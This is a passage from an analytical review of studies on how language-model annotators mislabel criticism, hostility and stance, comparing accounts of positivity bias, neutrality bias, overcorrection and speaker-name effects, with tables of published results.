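The number of comments GPT-4 assigned to each tactic gives a better idea of the direction of its errors, and it follows from the published precision and recall:

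| Tactic | Human labels | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem | 270 | 210 | 129 | 226 | 309 |
| Content threat | 87 | 45 | 11 | 30 | 372 |
| Logical disqualification | 146 | 212 | 303 | 185 | 128 |

The first three columns fit the view that models read hostility too kindly. GPT-4 found too few attacks on people and posts, and too many challenges to reasoning. With the second prompt, it labelled more than half of the comments as logical disqualification, about twice as many as the human coders did. It also missed 160 of the 270 personal attacks. It probably mistook many of these for logical disqualification, but the totals do not show how it labelled individual comments.

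The answer format explains part of the shortfall. The human labels for the seven tactics add up to 647, so some comments had more than one label, and a model limited to one answer per comment had to leave some out. But this limit would lower the counts for every tactic, so it does not explain why GPT-4 used the logical disqualification label so much more often than humans did.

The pattern reversed with the fourth prompt, and GPT-4 found too many personal attacks and slightly too few challenges to reasoning. It labelled 372 comments as content threats, two-thirds of the collection and more than four times the human count. The number of hostile labels depended heavily on the prompt, and a fixed tendency to read kindly would not produce this reversal.

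Some individual mistakes do look like overly kind readings. GPT-4 interpreted "LET'S GO BRANDON", a coded insult aimed at Joe Biden, as support for someone named Brandon. The words are cheerful, and a reader who didn't know the code would make the same mistake. GPT-4 also read "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" as an attack on the content of a post. That is milder than reading it as a personal attack, but the researchers found that GPT-4 mistook each of these tactics for the other.

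### A misleading use of the word "positive"

Results in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) seem to support the view. The researchers showed discussion excerpts to ten experts in computational social science and six open models, including Llama 3.3 70B. For many excerpts, the models answered "Positive" where the experts answered "No". A quick reader could conclude that the models rated excerpts as friendly when people did not.

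But the labels describe what a facilitator should do, not the tone of the speakers. A facilitator's job is to keep a discussion constructive. "Positive" means the facilitator should encourage someone, for example by thanking them for a contribution. "Negative" means the facilitator should discourage something, such as rudeness. "No" means the facilitator should stay out, so an expert may give that answer for a discussion they think is perfectly friendly.

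In 36 cases, none of the experts agreed with the majority of the models. The researchers examined the five most extreme excerpts and found people telling stories or exchanging views, with little conflict. One was about gender, education and changes in the job market. The experts apparently thought these discussions needed no help, while the models favoured encouraging the speakers. The models were too ready to step in, but excerpts like these contain little criticism that they could have misread.

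The experts' disagreements confirm that the labels do not measure tone. They split evenly on whether an excerpt about political correctness called for positive or negative reinforcement. Those who chose negative reinforcement pointed to rising aggression, but they also noticed that the first two comments were polite and could merit encouragement. Either answer was defensible, depending on which part of the excerpt the reader considered more important.

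A surplus of excerpts where the experts wanted to discourage hostility but the models wanted to encourage the speakers would suggest that models overlook hostility. In a second experiment, models predicted when a real facilitator would step in. Most models intervened too rarely in debates, radio programmes and other settings outside forums, but too often in Wikipedia disputes, where discussions were escalating. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that safety training has made the models oversensitive to unsafe speech. They did not test this explanation, but it would mean that models read conflict too harshly.

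## The view that models flatten strong opinions into neutral ones

A model with neutrality bias would undercount criticism even if it had no positive bias, and it would undercount praise too. If one resident called the transport plan a disaster and another called it the best idea in decades, the model would label both comments neutral, and the analyst would conclude that few people have strong feelings about the plan.

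### What each account predicts for praise

Both accounts predict that models will undercount criticism, so an analyst can't separate them with complaints alone. They differ mainly on favourable comments:

| Comment on the transport plan | Label if models read too kindly | Label if models flatten opinions |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing the council has done in years" | Supportive | Neutral |
| "The new lanes open in May" | Neutral or supportive | Neutral |
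| "This plan will ruin the high street" | Constructive suggestion or neutral | Neutral |

A fair test therefore compares how often a model labels critical and supportive comments neutral. The two rates should be similar if the model flattens strong opinions, and much higher for critical comments if it has a positive-tone bias.

Totals can mislead here, because flattening also makes an unpopular plan look more popular. Suppose a model moves the same fraction r of supporters and opponents into the neutral group. Then:

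apparent balance = (1 − r) × (supporters − opponents)

If 10 of 100 comments support the plan, 60 oppose it and r is 0.4, the model labels 6 as supportive and 36 as opposed. The balance goes from −50 to −30, which looks like leniency even though the model treated both sides alike. With 60 supporters and 10 opponents, the same model would make a popular plan look less popular. The ratio stays at six to one both times, so it is a better guide to leniency than the balance.

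### Weibo posts about the war in Ukraine

The main evidence for flattening comes from three linked studies in Rogers and Zhang's *A bias towards neutrality?* (2025). For the first, they collected over 14,000 posts about the Russia-Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The posts date from February 2022 to July 2023.

They asked GPT-3.5 to summarise each narrative in the posts in at most 20 words and label it pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. The prompt included examples of slang for each side, such as "squid" for Ukrainian soldiers. It described neutral text as factual updates that report battlefield developments without assigning blame.

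Rogers and Zhang then read through the results with subject experts and corrected the labels they thought were wrong. Most corrections changed a neutral label to pro-Russian. GPT-3.5 had labelled most of the posts neutral, while the experts considered most of them pro-Russian.

The choice of labels changed the study's conclusion. The experts' labels indicated that Chinese state media and influencers were spreading Russian positions on Weibo, while GPT-3.5's labels indicated that the discussion was mostly neutral, which matches the Chinese government's officially neutral position on the war.

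### An attack on sanctions, summarised as advice

The experts classed one post as criticism of Western sanctions and "Russophobia", and labelled it pro-Russian. GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, and summarised it as criticising the effectiveness of sanctions, warning of a global crisis and advocating "cautious and responsible actions".

The summary begins with an attack and ends with advice, and it leaves out the Western countries that the experts thought the post was criticising. Someone who wants Russia to lose the war could still doubt that sanctions work, and hardly anyone opposes cautious and responsible action. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably call it neutral, or even a constructive suggestion.

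The kindness account predicts this kind of change, although the label fits the neutrality account. The prompt didn't offer "suggestion" as a label, so the choice of "neutral" can't show which account is right. Rogers and Zhang's table also gives the summary without the post, whose writer may have called for caution too.

Rogers and Zhang later gave the Weibo posts to four other models: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. Mistral, Qwen and Falcon summarised what appears to be the same post as saying that sanctions are ineffective and harm civilians, and labelled it "neutral". Llama's summary was the only one that blamed a particular country. It said that the United States is the only superpower that uses sanctions excessively, and Llama labelled the post "pro-Russia", as the experts had. The models were told to write the summary before the label, so a softened summary could have led to a softer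 label.

GPT-3.5 also softened praise. The experts classed another post as support for the Russian military, but GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, describing it as a discussion of Russians' trust in Putin and the impact of the Wagner incident, a mutiny by Russian mercenaries. The four other models labelled it "pro-Russia", and their summaries kept more of the post's claims. Three included the claims that 80% of Russians trust Putin and that Russia is stronger after the mutiny. The kindness account doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 would label a favourable post neutral.

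The experts labelled all five posts in the published sample pro-Russian, but the models often disagreed:

| Subject of the post | GPT-3.5 | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | Neutral | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Ukraine |
| British man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine |
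| Harm done by sanctions | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Russians' trust in Putin | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia |
| Hungary's refusal to support nuclear sanctions | Neutral | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral |

Of the 20 labels from the four later models, 8 matched the experts, 9 were neutral and 3 were pro-Ukraine. Flattening can't explain the three pro-Ukraine labels, which put the writer on the wrong side. Some of the models also seem to have misunderstood the posts. In Llama's summary of the first one, Russian forces captured the dead soldier's mother. Rogers and Zhang chose these posts to illustrate GPT-3.5's mistakes, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each error occurs.

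### Refusals and neutral labels

Rogers and Zhang suspected that models with stricter safety training would label more posts neutral. They took their measure of strictness from *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024), which tested seven open models with unfinished questions such as "Why do older women". The questions covered more than 170 social groups and resembled what people type into a search engine. A model could complete the question with a stereotype, refuse to answer, or do both.

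Leidinger and Rogers counted refusals in two ways. A simple rule flagged replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a separate classifier judged whether the reply amounted to a refusal. They also repeated the test with a safety prompt, an added instruction to behave responsibly. These are the results for the four models that Rogers and Zhang later used:

| Model | Refusals by the rule | Refusals by the rule, with safety prompt | Refusals by the classifier |
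|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 71.6% | 98.7% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 45.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40.4% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 0% | 29.4% |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps differ. Falcon often completed the stereotype and then apologised, which may be why the classifier found refusals that the rule missed.

When Rogers and Zhang gave these models the Weibo posts and the original prompt, all four labelled most posts neutral. Llama did so most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The order was the same for refusals, but the differences between models were much larger.

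The matching order is weak evidence for a link. Four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. These four also differ in size, and probably in how well they handle Chinese. Rogers and Zhang did not repeat the GPT-3.5 analysis to check that its labels were stable, and they describe no repeated runs for the other models. The gaps are so small that a second run might have changed the order.

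Falcon's result suggests that most of the neutral labelling had some other source. By the simple rule, Falcon refused nothing, yet it still labelled most posts neutral. Its writing was also much less positive than that of the other three models. Excluding refusals, its replies in Leidinger and Rogers's test averaged 48 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 to 91 for the others. If warm writing led to softer labels, Falcon's labels for the Weibo posts should have stood out, but they barely did.

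### Limits of the Weibo evidence

The experts corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of labelling the posts independently, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. Seeing the labels may have raised agreement, as with Consult, and hidden some of the model's mistakes. But if the experts checked the neutral posts more closely than the rest, they would have found more mistakes there.

Many of the experts' labels also depend on political context. The story about the British man and the refugee seems to be only about a failed relationship unless the reader knows that such stories can be used to stigmatise Ukrainian refugees. The prompt illustrated the pro-Russian stance only with slang for Ukrainian soldiers, which a post about Hungary's energy policy is unlikely to contain. A careful person with the same prompt might have labelled some of these posts neutral too.

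The five models are old, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all given the same prompt. Rogers and Zhang worry that researchers might treat such agreement as a reason to skip expert reading.

The most important gap is that Rogers and Zhang did not report what share of the pro-Ukrainian posts the models labelled neutral. If the models flattened opinions in general, that share should have been similar to the share for the other side. Opposition to abortion, which all three of Kotte's models undercounted in favour of the label "none", was likewise the majority position in its collection.

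Another study of Weibo, *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), found a shift towards positive sentiment. It examined the summaries that Weibo's own AI tool writes for trending hashtags. The tool first selects some of the posts and then summarises them, so the study compared the sentiment of all the posts, the selected posts and the summary. The tool favoured positive posts when selecting, and the summaries were even more positive than the selected posts.

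A general tendency towards neutrality would not produce this result. But summarising is a different task from labelling, and Weibo may have designed its tool to highlight positive posts. Also, Rogers and Zhang measured stance rather than sentiment.

### Scores that cluster in the middle

Flattening is easier to measure when models give scores on a scale, because an analyst can compare the average and the spread. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) mentions several earlier studies in which model evaluators avoided extreme scores. Those studies mostly concerned the quality of summaries and chatbot answers, not opinions.

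A model can also be both too kind and too neutral. *GUIDE* (2025), which presents a system for advising researchers on their ideas, compares model and human ratings of research papers. The human ratings had an average of 5.13 and a variance of 1.46. All the models gave higher average ratings, but their variances were only 0.10 to 0.26. A simple formula combines the two effects:

model score = c + k × (human score − 5.13)

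Here c is the model's average score, and k is the fraction of the difference between papers' human ratings that remains in the model's scores. The published variances imply that k was at most about 0.42. If, for example, c were 6.5 and k were 0.3, a paper that people rate 3 would get 5.9 from the model, and one they rate 8 would get 7.4. The model's score would be almost three points above the human rating for the weak paper and about half a point below it for the strong one. The model would therefore seem lenient if tested only on weak papers and harsh if tested only on strong ones.

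Newer models appear to flatten some kinds of judgement but not others. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. For political leaning, the models placed between 44% and 67% of texts in the middle third of the scale, compared with 19% for the human labels. For sentiment in film reviews, they used the middle slightly less than people did.

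The political result probably overstates the flattening. The texts were single sentences from American news articles, but the dataset classifies whole outlets as left, centre or right, and a sentence from a left-leaning newspaper can be neutral. The sentiment comparison probably understates the flattening, because averaging the scores of each review's 20 human raters pulls the result towards the middle. A model that matched a typical individual rater would therefore seem to avoid the middle.

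The scale can also move scores into or out of the middle. Jo and colleagues changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers. Each change moved about 20% of texts into a different third. On toxicity scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic". Since 0 was the midpoint, a harmless comment would count as moderately toxic. An analyst who finds many middle scores should therefore try another scale before attributing them to the model.

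### A second pass that favoured neutral labels

Researchers sometimes ask a model to check its own labels, hoping to remove mistakes. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, tested this with four mid-sized open models and four collections of tweets. Each model first labelled a tweet's stance towards a target such as face masks. The same model then received the tweet with its label, and either confirmed or replaced the label.

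| Collection | Share of neutral tweets | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tweets on Covid measures | 80.5% | 25.5% | 8.0% |
| American tweets on Covid | 34.2% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
| Politics and social issues | 26.8% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Company mergers | 77.7%, over two labels | 8.3% | 9.5% |

The last two columns are percentages of all tweets, averaged over the four models. The second pass produced a clear gain only on the German tweets, and even there one of the four models got worse. The F-score rose by 15.9 points for neutral tweets but fell by 4.4 points for favourable tweets and 1.7 for opposed ones. Beck and colleagues concluded that the second pass mainly changed stance labels to neutral. That helps when four-fifths of the tweets are neutral, because even a random change to "neutral" would usually be right. On the American Covid tweets, such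 a change would be right only about a third of the time.

On the German tweets, the second pass made labels less accurate for both favourable and opposed tweets, as expected if models flatten strong opinions into neutral ones. The other collections fit this explanation less well. On the American Covid tweets, the F-score fell by 15.0 points for opposed tweets but rose by 2.3 points for favourable ones, which looks more like positive-tone bias. On the merger tweets, labels for opposition became more accurate, and the F-score for neutral comments fell. The results also varied so much between models that most of these changes are unreliable.

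The wording of the second prompt may explain part of the shift towards neutral. The first prompt asked what stance the tweet expressed. The second told the model to choose "none" if the tweet expressed no "clear opinion". The model could label a sceptical question such as "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" as opposition under the first prompt and as neutral under the second. An analyst who added this instruction to improve accuracy could end up counting sceptical tweets as neutral.

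The German result also implies that the models' original labels were too rarely neutral, since the second pass recovered many neutral tweets to which the first had wrongly assigned a stance. Beck and colleagues saw the same mistake when they added other tweets by the same user to the first prompt. The extra context made the models mislabel some of the American Covid tweets that they had previously labelled correctly, and in 95.6% of these new errors they chose "favor" or "against".

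## The view that the error has no fixed direction

On this view, nobody can tell which way a model annotator will err without testing it on the task at hand. One model might undercount hostile comments on a transport plan while another overcounts them. The same model might miss opposition to the plan but see hostility where there is none. A model with a given prompt may still make the same mistake thousands of times rather than err at random, but a different model, task or topic could produce the opposite mistake just as consistently.

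### Kotte's audit of three models

Kotte makes the fullest case for this view in the audit mentioned earlier for its lenient and harsh models. The audit used six collections from TweetEval, a standard set of tests on tweets, covering hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each collection had between 280 and 860 tweets. Three models with about seven billion parameters each, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, labelled every collection under four prompts, for a total of 72 combinations of collection, model and prompt.

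Kotte was looking for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the most acceptable answer instead of the most accurate one. Such a bias need not produce mild labels. Training could make a model less likely to use an ugly label such as "hate speech", or more likely to use it because tolerating abuse looks worse than overreacting. On a divisive political question, the most acceptable answer may be the neutral one.

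With the plainest prompt, the error rates for harmful content were:

| Task | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 0.729 | 0.031 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 0.312 | 0.165 |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 0.263 | 0.181 |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 0.065 | 0.533 |

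Zephyr clearly showed leniency bias on offensive language, while Mistral and Qwen2.5 clearly overcorrected on hate speech. The direction of the error depended on the task as well as the model. Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged more than half of the harmless tweets when the label was "hate speech", but when it was "offensive", their miss rate on harmful tweets was higher than their false-alarm rate on harmless ones.

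The third pattern, neutrality bias, appeared on abortion. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were opposed, 16.4% in favour and 16.1% neither. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9%. All three used "none" too often. Kotte did not publish how the models labelled the tweets in favour, so it is unclear whether the models undercounted both sides or only the critics.

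### Errors that cancel out

Zephyr missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets in the hate speech collection and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones. These errors offset each other, so it labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, exactly the share in the reference labels.

The share that a model reports depends on both error rates and on the true prevalence p:

reported share = p × (1 − false benign rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

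With Zephyr's rates, the reported share is correct only when p is about 0.43. If the same rates held in other collections, Zephyr would label 26% of tweets as hateful where 5% were, and 60% where 80% were. A researcher who had checked only the total in Kotte's collection would trust the model and could then greatly understate the difference between a peaceful forum and a hateful one.

### The effect of the prompt

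Kotte's plain prompt instructed the model to read the text and return one label. The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant committed to fairness and avoiding harm, and added that it was being evaluated. A third prompt described it as a "deterministic text-classification function" with no opinions. The fourth instructed it to reason briefly before giving the label.

These are the shares of tweets that each model labelled as opposed to abortion (67.5% in the reference labels) or as hateful (43.0%):

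| Prompt | Opposed: Zephyr | Opposed: Mistral | Opposed: Qwen2.5 | Hateful: Zephyr | Hateful: Mistral | Hateful: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

The safety wording made Zephyr and Mistral undercount opposition even more, but slightly improved Qwen2.5's estimate. It also lowered all three models' estimates of hate speech, which made the estimates more accurate for the two models that had overcounted it and less accurate for Zephyr.

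Reasoning brought Mistral closest to the true level of opposition but moved Qwen2.5 further from it. In Zephyr's hate speech labels, reasoning reduced the false benign rate from 0.316 to 0.202 and, judging by the published figures, slightly reduced the false alarm rate, to about 0.22. Zephyr therefore became more accurate on both hateful and non-hateful tweets, but its estimate of prevalence went from correct to four points too high because the two kinds of error no longer cancelled out.

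No prompt changed the direction of the larger errors. All twelve estimates of opposition were too low, and all eight of Mistral's and Qwen2.5's estimates of hate speech were too high. In this audit, the direction of the error depended much more on the model and the task than on the prompt. Green and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4, which went from identifying too few personal attacks to identifying too many when it was asked a separate question about each tactic.

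### How far the audit can be trusted

Kotte's models are small and old, and the published results show the direction of error for only three of the six tasks. For the other three, sentiment, emotion and irony, Kotte reports only overall scores. A breakdown of the sentiment errors could have helped test for positive-tone bias by showing how often each model labelled negative tweets positive and how often it did the reverse.

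The result on abortion depends on 280 tweets about one topic. The undercount is far too large for a few tweets to explain, but some differences between prompts amount to a single tweet, such as Zephyr's 27.9% and 28.2%.

Kotte also asked the models for the author's stance "toward abortion", whereas the reference labels, from Mohammad and colleagues' collection, record stance towards the *legalisation* of abortion. Someone can dislike abortion and still want it to be legal. This mismatch should mainly affect tweets in favour of legalisation, so it probably doesn't explain why the models missed so many opponents.

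Kotte's short prompt is a likelier contributor. The human annotators could infer a stance from tweets that never mentioned abortion, such as the one about who speaks for the baby, but the prompt had no instruction for the models to do the same, so they could reasonably label such tweets "none".

### Harmless comments flagged as toxic

Kotte's audit was small, but other research supports its finding of overcorrection. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on comments that people had judged harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." as toxic. Every model raised more false alarms when a comment contained offensive words, but about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were on comments without any.

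Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models to imagine the situation behind short comments they had wrongly flagged. These scenes involved politics, debate and conspiracy more often than the scenes for comments the models had correctly passed. Models might therefore be too harsh on political criticism, although a scene that a model invents afterwards is weak evidence of why it flagged the comment.

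Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran a much larger test on current models, comparing their labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The crowd labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it that. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Qwen2.5, the model that overcorrected in Kotte's audit, flagged 57%.

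The two Claude models were stricter than the crowd on some comments and more lenient on others. On the smaller sample, Haiku missed 35% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. In 1,000 comments, of which about 75 would be toxic, it would miss about 26 and raise about 174 false alarms. It would therefore flag far too many comments as toxic overall, even though its false benign rate was higher than its false alarm rate.

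Many of the false alarms came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 50.9% of those with four or more such words. The equivalent rate for a single human rater, compared with the majority of the others, rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue changed "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, and the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

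Some of the crowd labels may be too mild. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would take it as an insult, and an insult directed at the reader is arguably worse than one about somebody else. But such comments can't explain why Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

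The finding matters for criticism because critics often address the person they disagree with. A model might pass "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" but flag "Have you checked whether your scheme works at all?" This example is a prediction, since Yue measured toxicity rather than criticism.

### Harsh and lenient errors on related tasks

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar excess of harsh labels in Arabic. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in the Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan dialects, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra labelled between 1.14 and 1.49 times as many comments sexist as the human majority did, depending on the test set. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of its errors.

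The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist and that two smaller models, trained on the human labels, had classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as the claim that the hijab is obligatory for Muslim women. Another 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. The prompt already contained the annotators' definition of sexism, so a different definition can't fully explain the errors. The annotators may also have been more tolerant of such advice than other readers. However, all three had judged 23 of the 35 comments giving advice not to be sexist.

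The smaller models had nearly the same overall scores but made different errors. They missed between 12% and 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The direction of error for Jais-2, a language model built for Arabic, varied by dialect: it labelled too few Saudi and Moroccan comments sexist and too many Egyptian ones.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 mini labelled texts written by other models, it called 748 non-hateful texts hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments about immigration, found that model annotators flagged too many comments about border control. The second finding is closer to the misreading of criticism, because a demand for stricter borders can be a policy position rather than an attack on immigrants.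 But the effect was small, since the topic accounted for only about 3% of the disagreements between people and models, and for about 11 comments in the test set.

The models produced the opposite result on the Bengali posts in *MultiSoc-4D*, missing most of the hateful ones. They also failed to recognise 57.4% of the posts about subjects such as sport, technology and the economy. A positive-tone bias could hardly explain this second failure, but a tendency to choose default labels could.

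### Stance labels from current models

Newer models do not seem to have the strong tendency towards neutral labels that Kotte found on abortion. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models to label 2,584 Chinese conversations as for, against or neutral towards a target. Of GPT-5.6's 655 errors, 319 confused opposition with neutrality, 301 confused support with neutrality and only 35 confused support with opposition.

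Li and colleagues did not report the direction of those 620 neutral errors, but their scores limit how many could have gone each way. The F-scores and error counts imply that GPT-5.6 correctly labelled about 440 neutral conversations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 742. The collection must therefore contain at least 742 neutral conversations, and GPT-5.6 must have wrongly assigned a stance to at least 302 of them. At most 318 of its errors were real stances labelled neutral.

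GPT-5.6 therefore read a stance into neutral text at least about as often as it missed one. Its errors were also split almost evenly between supporters and opponents, with no sign of special leniency towards critics. The same calculation is inconclusive for Claude Sonnet 5, which may have used the neutral label too often.

### Loaded words in neutral statements

Chen and colleagues gave five older models 7,323 tweets and 12,748 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, all of which people had labelled neutral. GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, and its explanation was that the writer was not looking forward to work or school. It labelled a headline about "courageous Americans" overcoming "media pressure to be thin" positive, although the headline reads like satire.

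These are the shares of neutral texts that each model labelled positive or negative:

| Model | Tweets: positive | Tweets: negative | Reddit: positive | Reddit: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |

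All five models gave most of the neutral texts a positive or negative label, the reverse of neutrality bias. Three leaned clearly towards positive on the tweets, but all five leaned towards negative on the Reddit comments. An analyst who tested GPT-3.5 only on the tweets would have concluded that it labels text too positively.

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in vocabulary. The share of words in certain categories, such as emotion or money, correlated moderately to strongly with the rate of mislabelling. But the human labels may also have contributed. A small classifier trained on the tweets also leaned towards negative on the Reddit comments, labelling 43.2% of them negative and 14.0% positive, so the people who labelled those comments may have had a broader idea of what counts as neutral.

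If vocabulary does matter, comments that support the transport plan because it would reduce accidents and pollution could look negative.

### The same statement from different parties

Labels can also change when only the speaker's name changes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, took an earlier experiment on human coders and repeated it with two GPT and two Llama models. They gave the models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, each without a party name and then with the name of each of four parties. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

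Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. The human coders in the earlier experiment had also reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but not to the two parties nearer the centre. The bias persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore the party.

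Using the party's name to interpret a statement is sometimes reasonable. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be an offer of help or a threat, and knowing the speaker's party helps a reader judge which. But the models relied on the party's name more rigidly than people did. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while human coders changed similar shares in each direction.

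A name's effect on a model's answer is harder to justify when the sentence alone settles that answer. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models how positive each sentence was about the person named. The models favoured politicians on the left and in the centre, and gave more negative labels to those on the right and far right. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

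In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested sixteen models on sentences written so that the name could not affect the correct label, and found the same political pattern. The models also favoured Western countries over poorer ones and penalised defence and pharmaceutical companies. The same criticism could therefore get a milder or harsher label depending on its target.

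*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a test related to Spain's 2026 election in which the open model gpt-oss-20b played citizens with different values. These simulated citizens reacted to 1,075 posts, each shown both without a named author and under each of three party leaders' names. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo as the author lowered average support by 0.10, and naming the radical-right leader Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19. The model was imitating readers who were free to dislike a politician, so the result doesn't show that it would mislabel the content of a post.

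The effect of a party's name also depends on the subject of the statement. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated their test with 200 statements on mostly less divisive issues, they found no systematic difference between parties. Naming any party made GPT-3.5 more likely to label a statement negative and GPT-4o less likely to do so.

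## The view that instructions and human labels are at fault

Sceptics argue that when a model's labels are milder than the human ones, this shows bias only if the human labels are sound and the instructions do not themselves favour mild labels. Suppose the codebook for the transport plan has a rule to choose "neutral" when in doubt. A model that labels "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" neutral is then following the codebook. If the human coders forgot the rule and marked the question critical, an analyst comparing the two sets of labels will count the model's correct label as an error.

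### An audit of polarising language in news

Sound human labels are hard to get for contested language, as a 2026 audit of polarising language in news illustrates. The auditors compared labels for 12 articles from 36 crowd workers, a committee of experts and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reported agreement as F1, the F-score of earlier sections, which combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's positive labels that the annotator found:

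F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They also reported alpha, whose formula is:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The models' article-level F1 was 0.707 against the experts and 0.530 against the crowd. The experts and the crowd reached only 0.494 against each other, with an alpha near 0.07, which means they disagreed about 93% as much as chance would predict. F1 overstates their agreement, because two groups that each marked a random half of the texts would also reach about 0.5, with an alpha of about zero.

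A researcher with only the crowd's labels would therefore have rated the models much lower than one with only the experts' labels. The crowd agreed with the experts even less than the models did, so a gap between model and crowd is weak evidence of model bias. The experts could be wrong too, and 12 articles is a small sample.

One result did suggest a bias, because the models had lower recall on inflammatory language (they missed more of it). The auditors attributed this to safety training, which is plausible if models that avoid writing inflammatory language also avoid labelling text as inflammatory. But the prompts told the models to choose "No Polarizing Language" when unsure, so they may have missed some passages only because they followed this instruction.

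The models' compliance with the rule doesn't fully explain the result either. The rule covered every kind of polarising language, so on its own it should have lowered recall for all of them. It would have lowered recall more for inflammatory language only if the models were uncertain about those passages more often. This could have happened if, for example, an article quoted somebody else's insult and it was unclear whether to count it.

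### A control run

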